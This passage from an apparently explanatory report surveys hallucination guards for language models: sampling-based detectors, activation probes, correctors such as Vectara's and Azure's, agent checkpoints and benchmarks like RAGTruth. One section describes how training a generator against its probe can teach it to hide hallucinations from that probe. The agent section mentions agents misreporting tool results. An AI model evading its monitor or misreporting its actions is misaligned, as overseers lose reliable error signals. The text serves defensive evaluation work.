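| All ten differ | −(10 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

A model that writes a paragraph again may mention different things, so Farquhar and colleagues checked biographies written by GPT-4 one claim at a time. They split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 each question three more times. This generates a lot of extra text to check one answer. The method can also group the replies incorrectly. In one example, some replies gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, and the method counted this as disagreement.

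The researchers tested short answers to questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Some of the questions come with passages, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The scores therefore apply to answers from memory, not to answers from a RAG system.

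### Mistakes that never vary

Suppose the bag drop closes 90 minutes before departure, but the generator learned "60 minutes" from an outdated web page. It gives that answer ten times out of ten, so the semantic entropy is 0 and the guard passes it. A correct answer given only eight times out of ten would look riskier. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with such systematic errors.

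Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), who developed the other method called HalluGuard, mathematically divide an answer's distance from the truth into two parts. The first is how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and the second is how far this particular answer is from that average. Asking the model the same question again can reveal only the second part.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more replies for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means that the guard tended to rate the errors as safer than the correct answers. This is almost true by definition, because self-consistent errors never vary and some correct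 answers do.

More worryingly, in their comparison of nine 2024 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If the pattern holds for newer models, sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A guard can also reword the question instead of repeating it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using about ten rewordings per question and several instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions that a model first got wrong, at least one version produced the right answer. For 36%, the model gave a wrong answer every time, and for the remaining 2% it never found the right answer but expressed doubt at least once. Even within the 62%, only 13 to 17%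 of the rewordings of a typical question produced the right answer, so a guard could not find it by majority vote.

(Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use that word for the errors that vary, so the two papers' results are easy to mix up.)

When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the models did so at least once for most of the persistent errors. Only 4% of the wrongly answered questions still got a wrong answer every time, with no expression of doubt. Readers have the least reason to question these errors, and seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them on average, although the miss rate varied widely between detectors.

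### Combining agreement with self-assessment

Cleanlab, a company that sells tools for data quality and AI reliability, tries to cover this blind spot with its Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). Despite its name, TLM is a layer around an existing language model. According to Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, it combines the model's assessment of its own answer, agreement across sampled answers, and probabilities. Cleanlab's *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* adds that TLM can score any pair of prompt and response, even if a person wrote the response. If the prompt includes documents, the sampled answers draw on them, so TLM also works in a RAG system. Customers can set the number of samples and turn self-assessment on or off, as LlamaIndex's *Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* explains.

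An earlier method by two Cleanlab researchers shows how such a blend can work. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, sample five more answers and score how well each agrees with the original, mainly with a natural language inference model. The average is the agreement score. They then ask the model two multiple-choice questions about whether its answer was correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and the average is the self-assessment score. They chose multiple choice because models that rated their confidence from 0 to 100 nearly always gave more than 90. The final formula is:

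confidence = 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-assessment

Chen and Mueller added self-assessment partly because a model can give the same nonsensical answer every time, but its benefit is limited because it makes up only 30% of the confidence score. If the generator repeats a wrong answer in all five samples but rejects it in both follow-up questions, the confidence is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. An answer that it repeats in only three of five samples but fully endorses scores almost the same, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. If the model repeats a mistake in every sample and fully endorses it, the confidence is 1.

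Those weights are from 2023, and TLM may use others. A buyer should also ask who will maintain the product, because Handshake acquired Cleanlab in January 2026 and Cleanlab's team will now focus on leading Handshake's AI research (Chowdhry, 2026, *Handshake Acquires Cleanlab To Build Data Quality And Evaluation Capabilities*).

### Reading the generator's activations

Unlike sampling, which uses only the generator's text, a probe uses the generator's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces to represent each token. The probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether a token is part of a hallucination. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Running it adds almost no computation, because the generator has to compute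 the activations anyway.

Training a probe takes many examples of true and false tokens. To collect these, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had several open models write long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities (names, dates, citations and similar details) and searched the web for evidence on each. If Claude found that the evidence did not support an entity, or could not find enough, all of that entity's tokens counted as hallucinated.

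Those labels are too broad for some phrases, such as "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final digits are wrong. The researchers therefore trained the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a false phrase and low scores to every token in a true one.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of true entities, the probe detected 65% of the false ones and semantic entropy detected 39%. However, on short trivia answers by a smaller Llama model, the two methods performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.91.

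Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with a similar classifier averaging only 0.69. They trained it on 400 questions per dataset, while Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers, which may explain some of the difference.

Probes also detect self-consistent errors, which the model repeats every time, but less well than errors that vary. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, AUROC fell from 0.86–0.96 on varying errors to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones. On a different dataset, AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.69–0.79. That is much better than semantic entropy, but a company whose questions differ from the training data should expect results in this lower range.

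Errors that wrongly connect real things are harder to detect with a probe that looks for invented entities. For example, "Charles Lindbergh made the first aeroplane flight across the English Channel" is false because Louis Blériot made that flight, but both Lindbergh and the Channel are real.

### Stopping an answer partway through

A probe scores each token as the generator produces it, so the system can stop before it finishes a false statement. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score passed the threshold, the system stopped and replied with something like "I don't know".

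For this trial, the researchers used a stronger probe that also slightly adjusts the generator's weights. It can detect more, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on the long answers, but the adjustments can change what the generator writes. They limited this by penalising any change in the generator's next-token probabilities.

Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. As the researchers lowered the threshold, it attempted fewer questions and a larger share of its answers were correct. But reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also meant withholding about half of its correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues call impractical for real use.

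### Using one model to read another

A company can attach a probe to an open-weight model that it runs itself. The provider of a closed model can do the same, but its customers usually receive only text, not activations.

Customers of a closed model can work around this by having an open model read the closed model's answer and applying a probe to the open model. Obeso and colleagues tested this on five open models. When they applied one model's probe to another model's answers, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's answers. The company has to pay to run the open model, but it needs neither a source text nor access to the generator.

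The probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because a small reader lacks the information needed to identify a statement as true. This is a problem for a company that wants to check one of the strongest closed models with a small, cheap reader. A second model may still help with mistakes that the generator always repeats, since Tan and colleagues detected more of them by combining probes from two models.

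*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes a detector for RAG systems that still needs a source text. A small open model reads the source, the question and the answer, and the software measures how much each part of the model's attention mechanism draws on the source while processing the answer. If the answer is faithful, the model's attention should keep returning to the source. A classifier combines these measurements with others, including the score from Vectara's HHEM.

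On RAGTruth, the collection of annotated answers, the best version of each reader had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. A reader with 0.5 billion parameters scored almost as well as one with 9 billion. But on a benchmark not used in training, the readers' balanced accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below MiniCheck's. Singh and colleagues attribute this to their training data, in which they had cut every source text to 1,200 characters, while sources in the benchmark averaged around 3,000.

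They also report that the method works equally well on answers from GPT-4, Mistral and Llama models. This comparison is not good evidence, because their processed data no longer recorded which model wrote each answer, so they split the answers into artificial groups. A company that has a source text would do better to start with MiniCheck, which is also simpler.

### Training the generator to satisfy its probe

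A developer could also use a probe to train the generator, by rewarding answers that the probe scores as low-risk. The generator can then learn to hallucinate less, but it can also learn to produce activations that don't trigger the probe when it hallucinates. The scores improve either way, so the developer can no longer use them to tell how often the generator is wrong.

To tell the two apart, the developer needs a check that was not used in the training, such as having people look up a sample of the claims. The developer also needs to retest the probe, because an AUROC of 0.87 measured before the training applies only to the generator as it was then.

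Training can change a generator's answers even when it doesn't reward better ones. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that adjust the generator's weights only to detect hallucinations, but when they put little restraint on the adjustments, some generators also became more likely to admit uncertainty. This side effect was welcome, but they saw it in only a few examples, and other adjustments might have harmful effects.

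### Guards that search for evidence

Some guards find their own source text. Obeso and colleagues describe three such methods, SAFE, FActScore and FacTool. Like many groundedness guards, these methods check an answer claim by claim, but they retrieve the evidence from outside sources. For the question about the bag drop, such a guard could look up the times on the airport's website and compare them with those in the answer.

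The main drawbacks are cost and delay. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and calls to a language model. If each claim takes three searches and one call, a biography with 30 claims takes 90 searches and 30 calls. A customer in a chat window probably won't wait for all of these to finish, though an analyst who needs a report by the next morning can.

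A guard that searches for evidence can still make mistakes. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from a similar system, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, and tested it by planting 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. It found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. At these rates, if 5% of the entities in a company's answers were false, only about one in five of the guard's flags would be correct. Newer models may do better.

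The evidence can be wrong, just as a company's own documents can. Alansari and Luqman point out that retrieval-based methods depend heavily on the quality of the outside knowledge. The guard might find the same outdated bag-drop page that misled the generator in training.

Still, outside evidence can correct errors that the generator cannot correct from what it has learned. Among the methods that Kim and colleagues compared, those that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, while the rest corrected almost none. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also supports using several methods. It compares several families of detectors on answers by a small Llama model, and none was best on every benchmark. Checking against evidence was highly competitive when reference information was available, while methods based on activations or uncertainty did better on school mathematics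 than the paper's own method.

A company could save money by running a probe on every answer and looking up only the claims it flags, but as with HaluGate, the search cannot catch errors that the probe misses.

### When is detection possible in principle?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether any algorithm could be guaranteed to detect whether a language model hallucinates. Their mathematical set-up assumes a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector knows the list but not which world is real. It sees the real world's true statements one at a time, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds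 if its guesses are always right from some point on, no matter how late.

One proof shows that a detector can succeed in every case exactly when an algorithm could work out which world is real from the same true statements the detector receives. Earlier work by Gold and Angluin on learning languages from examples showed that the algorithm's task is impossible for most lists of possible worlds.

An example shows why true statements may not be enough. Suppose an airline numbers its vouchers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Either all of them are valid, or only those up to some last number are. The chatbot says that every voucher is valid, and the detector sees only valid vouchers. Once it has seen numbers 1 to 500, it still can't tell whether the chatbot is right. If it decides that the chatbot is right, 500 may be the last valid number. If it decides that the chatbot is wrong, number 501 may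 turn up next. No rule for deciding ends up right in every possible world. (The paper has a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some whole number, but there the detector can succeed. The smallest number it sees will eventually be the one that defines the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.)

This difficulty disappears if the detector receives false statements labelled as false. It compares each one with what the model would produce, and reports a hallucination as soon as one matches. Suppose voucher 500 is the last valid one, but the chatbot says "voucher 501 is valid". The detector will eventually receive that statement with the label "false", which proves that the chatbot hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues show that this method works for every list of worlds their set-up allows.

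Neither result settles whether a company's guard will work. The researchers argue that detection is harder in practice than in their analysis, which assumes unlimited computing power, training examples without mistakes and statements that are clearly true or false. The impossibility result, however, concerns guaranteed success in every possible world, and a guard that catches 65% of errors can be useful without a guarantee. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that the theorem does not stop a model's internal signals from being predictive on average.

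The positive result depends on the even stronger assumption that every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label. A company with all those labels could look up each claim and would not need a guard. The detector also evaluates the language model as a whole rather than the answer a customer is about to receive.

The theorem gives a reason to collect labelled mistakes as well as good answers, as the developers of MiniCheck and the probes did. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled mistakes a detector needs and whether it can still succeed when some labels are wrong.

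## Where does the guard sit, and what does it do when it finds an error?

A guard can check an answer before anyone sees it, while the generator is still writing it, or days later in a log. If the generator is part of an agent, a guard can also check each action before the agent takes it. The timing determines which harm the guard can still prevent:

| When the check runs | What it can still prevent | Delay |
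|---|---|---|
| On the finished answer | A customer reads a wrong answer | Under 0.2 seconds for a small classifier, several seconds for a large judge |
| During generation | A customer reads the rest of a wrong answer | Almost none |
| On a sample of logged answers | More customers get the same wrong answer | None |
| Before a tool call | An agent refunds the wrong booking | Added to each action |

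### The cost of waiting

A guard that waits for the finished answer can check every claim in it, but the customer has to wait for both the answer and the check. HaluGate typically adds 76 milliseconds, far less than the two to five seconds a GPT-4 judge takes. vLLM estimates that the generator takes 5 to 30 seconds, so few customers would notice the delay from HaluGate. The 76-millisecond figure is for a fairly short source text, however. Detection alone takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of context and 365 milliseconds with 16,000.

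Checking finished answers delays the first words a customer sees by more than the guard's computing time. Many chatbots display words as the generator produces them, but a company that checks finished answers has to give this up. The customer sees an empty screen until the generator and the guard are both done. Microsoft warns its customers that checking every response before delivery affects both response quality and latency.

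A probe can run during generation with almost no delay. In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, Badu (2026) tested such a detector on an 8-billion-parameter model. It added 0.3 milliseconds to the 24.1 the model needed per token, or less than a tenth of a second over a 256-token answer. Badu lists 120.5 milliseconds per token for sampling five answers and 48.2 for a separate inference model, but these figures appear to be calculated rather than measured, since they are exactly five times and twice the model's own time. The actual delays could be shorter, because a company could generate the five answers in parallel, and HaluGate's figures suggest that a separate classifier needs far less time.

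A detector can also give a useful warning early in the answer. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC was only 4.9 points lower after the first 5% of an answer than after the whole answer, on exam questions that require several steps of reasoning. A version that reads only the question can run alongside the generator from the start. Either would give the system time to fetch more documents before the customer has waited long. If the chatbot displays words immediately, though, the customer may already have read the false date. In Badu's tests, the risk score crossed its threshold about one token after an error began, so delaying the display by a few words might be enough to prevent this.

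Checks on logged answers delay nobody, so a company can use a slow judge or a person. They come too late for the customer who got the wrong answer, unless somebody contacts that customer, but they can stop the mistake from reaching others. A daily review might find an invented 90-day rule after ten customers have read it instead of a thousand. According to Microsoft, a falling groundedness score across many answers can also reveal a problem with a model update or the search step.

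Microsoft's tools, described in *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), score a sample of live conversations and can turn logged conversations into test cases. The software picks the conversations that look most informative, which is a sensible way to find mistakes. But a company needs a random sample to measure its escape rate, because suspicious conversations contain more errors than ordinary ones.

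For agents, a check on the final message often comes too late. If an agent refunds the wrong booking and then accurately reports what it did, its message is grounded, but the money has already been sent. Microsoft's Task Adherence feature compares a planned tool call with the agent's instructions before the call takes effect. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard from June 2026, defines five checkpoints: the input, the language model, the agent's state, tool execution and the output. The company deploying the agent still has to choose which checks to run there. A judge that takes two to five seconds per tool call would add 20 to 50 seconds to a task with ten calls, so it makes sense to keep slow checks for irreversible actions.

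### Deciding whether to check at all

HaluGate saves time by not fact-checking every answer. Its first stage, a small classifier called Sentinel, takes about 12 milliseconds to predict from the user's prompt whether the answer will need fact-checking. For example, the answer to "When was Einstein born?" needs checking, but a poem about autumn doesn't. Skipping the poem also prevents false alarms, since a poem is full of claims that no document supports. Only prompts that Sentinel classifies as factual go on to the second stage, the token-level detector and the inference model that reviews its flags.

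If the question is factual but there is no tool result to compare the answer with, HaluGate labels the answer "unverified" and skips the second stage. This is less misleading than passing the answer without a label, which would look like approval.

vLLM trained Sentinel on 50,000 prompts from 14 datasets and reports an accuracy of 96.4% on validation data. It also reports an efficiency gain of 72.2% in workloads where about 35% of prompts are not factual. Those two numbers do not fit together easily. If all checks took equally long, skipping 35% of them would save at most 35% of the work, so the skipped prompts must have been unusually expensive or vLLM must have counted something else. An airline's chatbot would save much less, because nearly all its customers ask factual questions.

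Any factual question that Sentinel misclassifies gets no check, however good the detector is. Sentinel also classifies requests to debug code as needing no check, although a model can easily write code that calls a nonexistent function. A company whose generator writes code would need a different rule.

### Five responses to a flag

HaluGate can block the answer, insert a warning into the text, attach the warning as a hidden header that other software reads, or only log the problem. A company can build other responses on top of these, and the right response depends on the reader and the error.

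**Withholding the answer** suits short replies where a mistake would have serious consequences. If a customer asks whether the airline pays bereavement refunds after travel and the guard flags the "yes", the rest of the reply isn't worth keeping. The guard's threshold for flagging determines how many good answers are withheld by mistake.

The guard can warn the reader about a possible error, but a warning helps only if the reader acts on it. An analyst who has the source documents open can check a highlighted figure in seconds, while a customer on a phone usually can't.

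**The guard can trigger a new search and have the generator try again.** If a customer asks about taking a dog in the hold and the search returns the rules for dogs in the cabin, the generator can't give a supported answer until it has the right page. HaluGate's labels could help identify these cases, since an unverifiable claim may mean that the search failed, while a contradicted one suggests that the generator misread a page it had.

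If the documents were fine, the guard can return the flagged answer to the generator with an explanation. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on 450 answers by Llama 2 7B, a small and old model. When the model was given only the detector's verdict, 29 answers changed from hallucinated to clean. When it was also given a token-level explanation, 36 did. A related version of the same detector classified the answers as hallucinated or clean, so the test somewhat favours the method.

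**The guard can pass a case to a person** when it depends on judgement or on facts that are in no document. For example, if a relative died while the customer was already travelling, an employee may have to decide whether the rule against late requests applies. A company can use HaluGate's headers to send such cases to a review queue.

The guard can **correct** the error rather than withhold the whole answer. This suits a ten-paragraph summary with one wrong date, which is still mostly useful. Correction is the most attractive response commercially, because the customer gets a complete answer and no employee has to read it. It is also the only response in which the guard writes its own text, and that text can be wrong too.

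### Vectara's Hallucination Corrector

Vectara launched its Hallucination Corrector in May 2025 and markets it as a guardian agent. According to VentureBeat, HHEM first scores the generator's answer, and the corrector runs if the risk passes a threshold. Vectara's *Hallucination correction* explains that the corrector receives the answer and the source documents, finds the unsupported parts, and returns a revised answer with an explanation of what it changed and why. It is supposed to make only the smallest changes needed to restore agreement with the source.

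When the guard corrects an answer, the company decides what to show the user. Vectara (2025) suggests silently replacing the answer, highlighting the edits, or keeping the original and offering the correction as a suggestion. Silent replacement suits a customer chat. For a financial report, an employee would probably want to see each edit, because changing one word can reverse a conclusion.

Vectara does not list the customer's question among the corrector's inputs, so the corrector can return text that agrees with the documents but no longer answers the question.

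Vectara says the corrector consistently reduces hallucination rates to below 1% for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) reports about 0.9% from "initial testing". Neither names the test questions, the models or the method of deciding what still counted as a hallucination, so a buyer can't tell what the claim means.

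Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which describes experiments with an earlier version of the corrector, gives the best clue to how the 0.9% was measured. Vectara took summaries by 15 models from its own hallucination leaderboard, corrected them, and scored them with HHEM before and after. If the 0.9% comes from a similar test, it is the share of corrected answers that HHEM still flags. Such a test counts any hallucination that HHEM misses as correct text, both before and after correction. The product also uses HHEM to decide which answers to correct, so the hallucinations HHEM misses are the ones most likely to reach a customer.

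### What HCMBench measures

Vectara released *HCMBench*, a public toolkit for testing correctors, at the same time. The toolkit feeds answers and source texts from four datasets, including RAGTruth, to a corrector, then scores the corrected answers with automatic detectors. For comparison, it also scores a dummy corrector that returns every answer unchanged. To identify correctors that rewrite too much, it uses ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases the corrected answer shares with the original.

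In Vectara's own results, both versions of its corrector did much better than the dummy. Vectara scored the results by a majority vote of HHEM, a version of MiniCheck and a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B. That is better evidence than a score from HHEM alone, because other organisations developed two of the three scorers.

But every score in HCMBench is automated, and automated detectors do badly on one of its four datasets. *FaithBench* (2024), which introduced that dataset, compared detectors with human annotators on summaries by modern models, and the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%, not much better than guessing. Detectors may have improved since 2024, and the dataset deliberately contains only difficult cases, but those are the cases where a company most needs to know whether a correction was right.

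### Scoring well by deleting

A blank page contains no hallucinations. A corrector can therefore raise its groundedness score by removing text, whether or not the text was wrong.

In one of Vectara's examples, the source text says only that Angela Bassett, born on August 16, 1958, is an American actress. The generator added that she is known for *Black Panther* and *A Star Is Born*. She appeared in the first film but not the second. The corrected version drops both films and gives her date of birth instead. The source fully supports this version, but readers don't learn what she is famous for.

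Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this effect. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. A language model checked each claim against the source, and 3,014 failed. The researchers compared three ways to handle the failed claims. The first deleted them. The second replaced each claim with the most similar passage of the source, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. The third had a small model rewrite each claim, and used replacement or deletion if the rewrite failed.

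The check rejected any new text with a name, number or date that was not in the source, and then tested the text for support again. It was strict: the small model proposed 1,686 rewrites, of which 913 passed. Llama 3.1 70B, one of three judges, gave these results:

| Treatment | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
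| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion looks best, although it kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order, but their rates differed widely. After rewriting, one judge still found hallucinations in 65% of answers and another in 98%. Human annotators had found them in only 81% of the original answers, so at least some of what the judges flagged was probably not hallucinated.

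Much of the deleted text was probably fine too. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 2,584 of the rejected claims to the human annotations, and 60% of those contained nothing marked as unsupported. Correction also changed 83.5% of the 176 answers that the detector had flagged but annotators considered clean. A company that corrects answers silently wouldn't hear about these losses from customers, because they never see the original answer.

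ROUGE would show that a third of the text had been removed, but not whether the removal was justified. Measuring how much text survives can also mislead. In one case, the generator had called a restaurant's ambiance "classy and casual", and the replacement step put in a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The length of the answer hardly changed, but the sentence was now about the menu instead of the ambiance. The researchers did not measure whether the corrected answers were still useful.

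### Corrections that add errors

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against European treatment guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. The researchers then checked the rejected claims by hand, and a practising internist confirmed each suspected hallucination.

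The cycle of checking and rewriting reached a stable result in 85 to 95% of cases, but stable results were not always correct. Rewriting had introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers. The checker also rejected 76 claims in the final answers, 27 of which were correct.

Even so, the system cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold. GPT-5.4 hallucinated often before correction because it had no documents to work from and guidelines change every few years. A RAG system that makes few errors gains less from correction, and each false alarm can still lead the corrector to spoil a correct sentence.

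### Correction in Azure

Microsoft announced a similar feature for its cloud service Azure in September 2024. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the steps. When the guard finds an ungrounded sentence, it sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source text. If the source contains something related, the model rewrites the sentence to match. If not, the system may remove the whole sentence, so Azure can also improve groundedness by deleting text.

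The main difference between the two products is that Vectara explains every correction, while Azure explains its flags only in a slower reasoning mode, which Microsoft recommends for development and debugging. Azure also has separate settings for medical and general text, and for summaries and answers to questions. It officially supports only English. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* still labels the correction feature a preview, and The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft does not guarantee the feature is perfectly accurate.

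In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a customer asks for the current interest rate, and the generator answers 5%. The source text reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so Azure changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This removes the unsupported figure but leaves out the date, so a customer who asks in 2026 gets a two-year-old rate with no sign of its age. Microsoft advises companies to keep their sources up to date, which would solve the problem here, but a better correction would have kept the date.

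### Four kinds of mistake by an agent

Suppose an airline replaces its chatbot with an agent that can look up bookings and issue refunds. It can now make mistakes before it has written a word to the customer:

| Mistake | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | The agent calls a fee-waiver function that doesn't exist | Compare the name with the list of available tools |
| Invented argument | It calls the real refund function with a made-up booking number | Trace each value to the conversation or a database record |
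| Misreported tool result | The refund function returns "pending", but the agent says the money has arrived | Compare the message with the tool's output |
| False statement to another agent | It tells a second agent that the policy allows late requests | Compare the statement with the policy itself |

Ordinary code catches a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and the call usually fails anyway, but the agent may carry on as if it had worked. An invented argument is worse, because a made-up booking number can have the right format and belong to another customer. Task Adherence might miss this error, since the agent was supposed to refund a booking.

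HaluGate is designed to catch agents misreporting a tool's results. It uses the tool's output as the source text, so a company doesn't need to set up a separate search for evidence. It doesn't check whether the agent called the right tool or gave it the right values, so it won't flag an agent that looks up the wrong customer's booking and reports it accurately.

False statements between agents are hard to catch because the second agent treats the first one's message as a source. If the first agent invents a 90-day refund rule, the second can issue a refund and give an explanation that the message fully supports. Either a guard on the second agent needs access to the original policy, or the company has to check messages between agents as carefully as those to customers.

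One method in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) represents the exchanges between agents as a graph that changes over time and searches it for unusual points where errors spread or grow. In another, agents cross-examine each other on every step of their reasoning, though this would not help the airline much if all its agents relied on the same false message.

### Checking database queries with GROUND

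Companies also use language models to turn employees' questions into database queries. An invented column usually causes an error message, but a wrong formula or a missing filter can produce a believable number. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives the example of a regional manager at a car retailer who asks for last month's service revenue. Without further guidance, the model added up revenue for the whole country and included orders that the company's definition excludes.

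Pillai, who works at Cox Automotive, developed a system called GROUND to prevent this. The generator receives the company's approved formulas and filters, the permitted ways to combine tables, and the rule for which records the user may see. Code then checks the query before it runs. If the query breaks a rule, the generator gets a list of the problems and up to three chances to fix them. It can also ask the user to clarify, or refuse if the company has no approved definition.

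Pillai compared GROUND with three simpler systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. The main test had 100 questions about an invented car retailer, 82 of which called for a query. Another 40 questions used real US vehicle-safety data:

| System | Rule broken, invented data | Correct result, invented data | Rule broken, real data | Correct result, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database structure only | 79% | 0% | 78% | 65% |
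| Search for relevant tables | 54% | 0% | 68% | 62% |
| Approved definitions, no checks | 40% | 50% | 33% | 68% |
| GROUND | 0% | 95% | 0% | 100% |

Pillai counts every broken rule as a hallucination, including access violations. This definition is too broad, and it exaggerates the difference between the systems. The three simpler systems were told who was asking but not which records that person was allowed to see, so they could hardly have followed the access rules.

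The zeros also need care because Pillai scored GROUND with its own checks, so GROUND had already sent back for revision any query that would have counted as an error. The correct results on real data are stronger evidence, since Pillai wrote the reference queries for those 40 questions by hand. In three later runs on the same questions, GROUND still got 97% right.

Pillai concludes that access rules need enforcement, not just good definitions. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because GROUND had the access rule and also checked the query, while the third system did neither. Only 9 of the 82 questions on invented data led to a revision, so the generator usually got the query right once it had the rules. The checks still matter for those nine, particularly where a mistake would show one dealer's records to another.

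GROUND used about five times as many tokens per question as the system with only the database structure (10,714 compared with 2,140) and took 7.8 seconds instead of 6.1. Most of the extra tokens come from the definitions in the prompt, which are the same for every question. A company could store the processed text and reuse it, which should lower the cost.

To find GROUND's limits, Pillai wrote 40 more questions on the real data, 16 of them about plausible measures that the company had never defined. GROUND broke no access or filter rules with any of four models, but it still invented measures. With Claude Opus 4.8, it did so on 7.5% of the questions in each of three runs, compared with about 55% for the two simplest systems. For example, when asked for a year-over-year change, it wrote its own growth formula when it should have refused. The generator had instructions to reject undefined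 measures, but the code could not reliably recognise a measure that was missing from its list.

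## How are guards tested, and how well do they score?

Researchers test a guard by running it on answers that people have already checked and comparing its verdicts with theirs. The people's verdicts, called labels, are treated as correct, so a guard's score depends partly on which answers are in the test set and how carefully people labelled them.

### Real answers, labelled by hand

Many developers test their guards on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 17,790 answers that six language models gave to the same 2,965 tasks. Each task asked the model to answer an everyday question from three web passages, describe a restaurant or bar from a database record and customer reviews, or summarise a news article. The researchers gave the models ordinary instructions, so any hallucinations occurred naturally.

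Human annotators then marked every phrase that the source text contradicted or did not support. Two people labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. One source recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model wrote that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures, which the annotators marked as a contradiction. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers when deciding whether there was any hallucination, but on only 78.8% of the individual phrases.

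The annotators also needed rules for doubtful cases. If a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source did not mention it, they marked a hallucination even though the statement might be true. They did the same if a field in the record was empty and the model treated that as "no". Niu and colleagues gave both kinds an extra tag so that a company with a looser definition of hallucination can leave them out.

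The six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers date from 2023. Four of them, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, hallucinated in 47 to 66% of their answers, compared with about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those four wrote roughly 90% of the hallucinated answers. A guard can therefore score well on RAGTruth by catching the mistakes of models that few companies would choose today.

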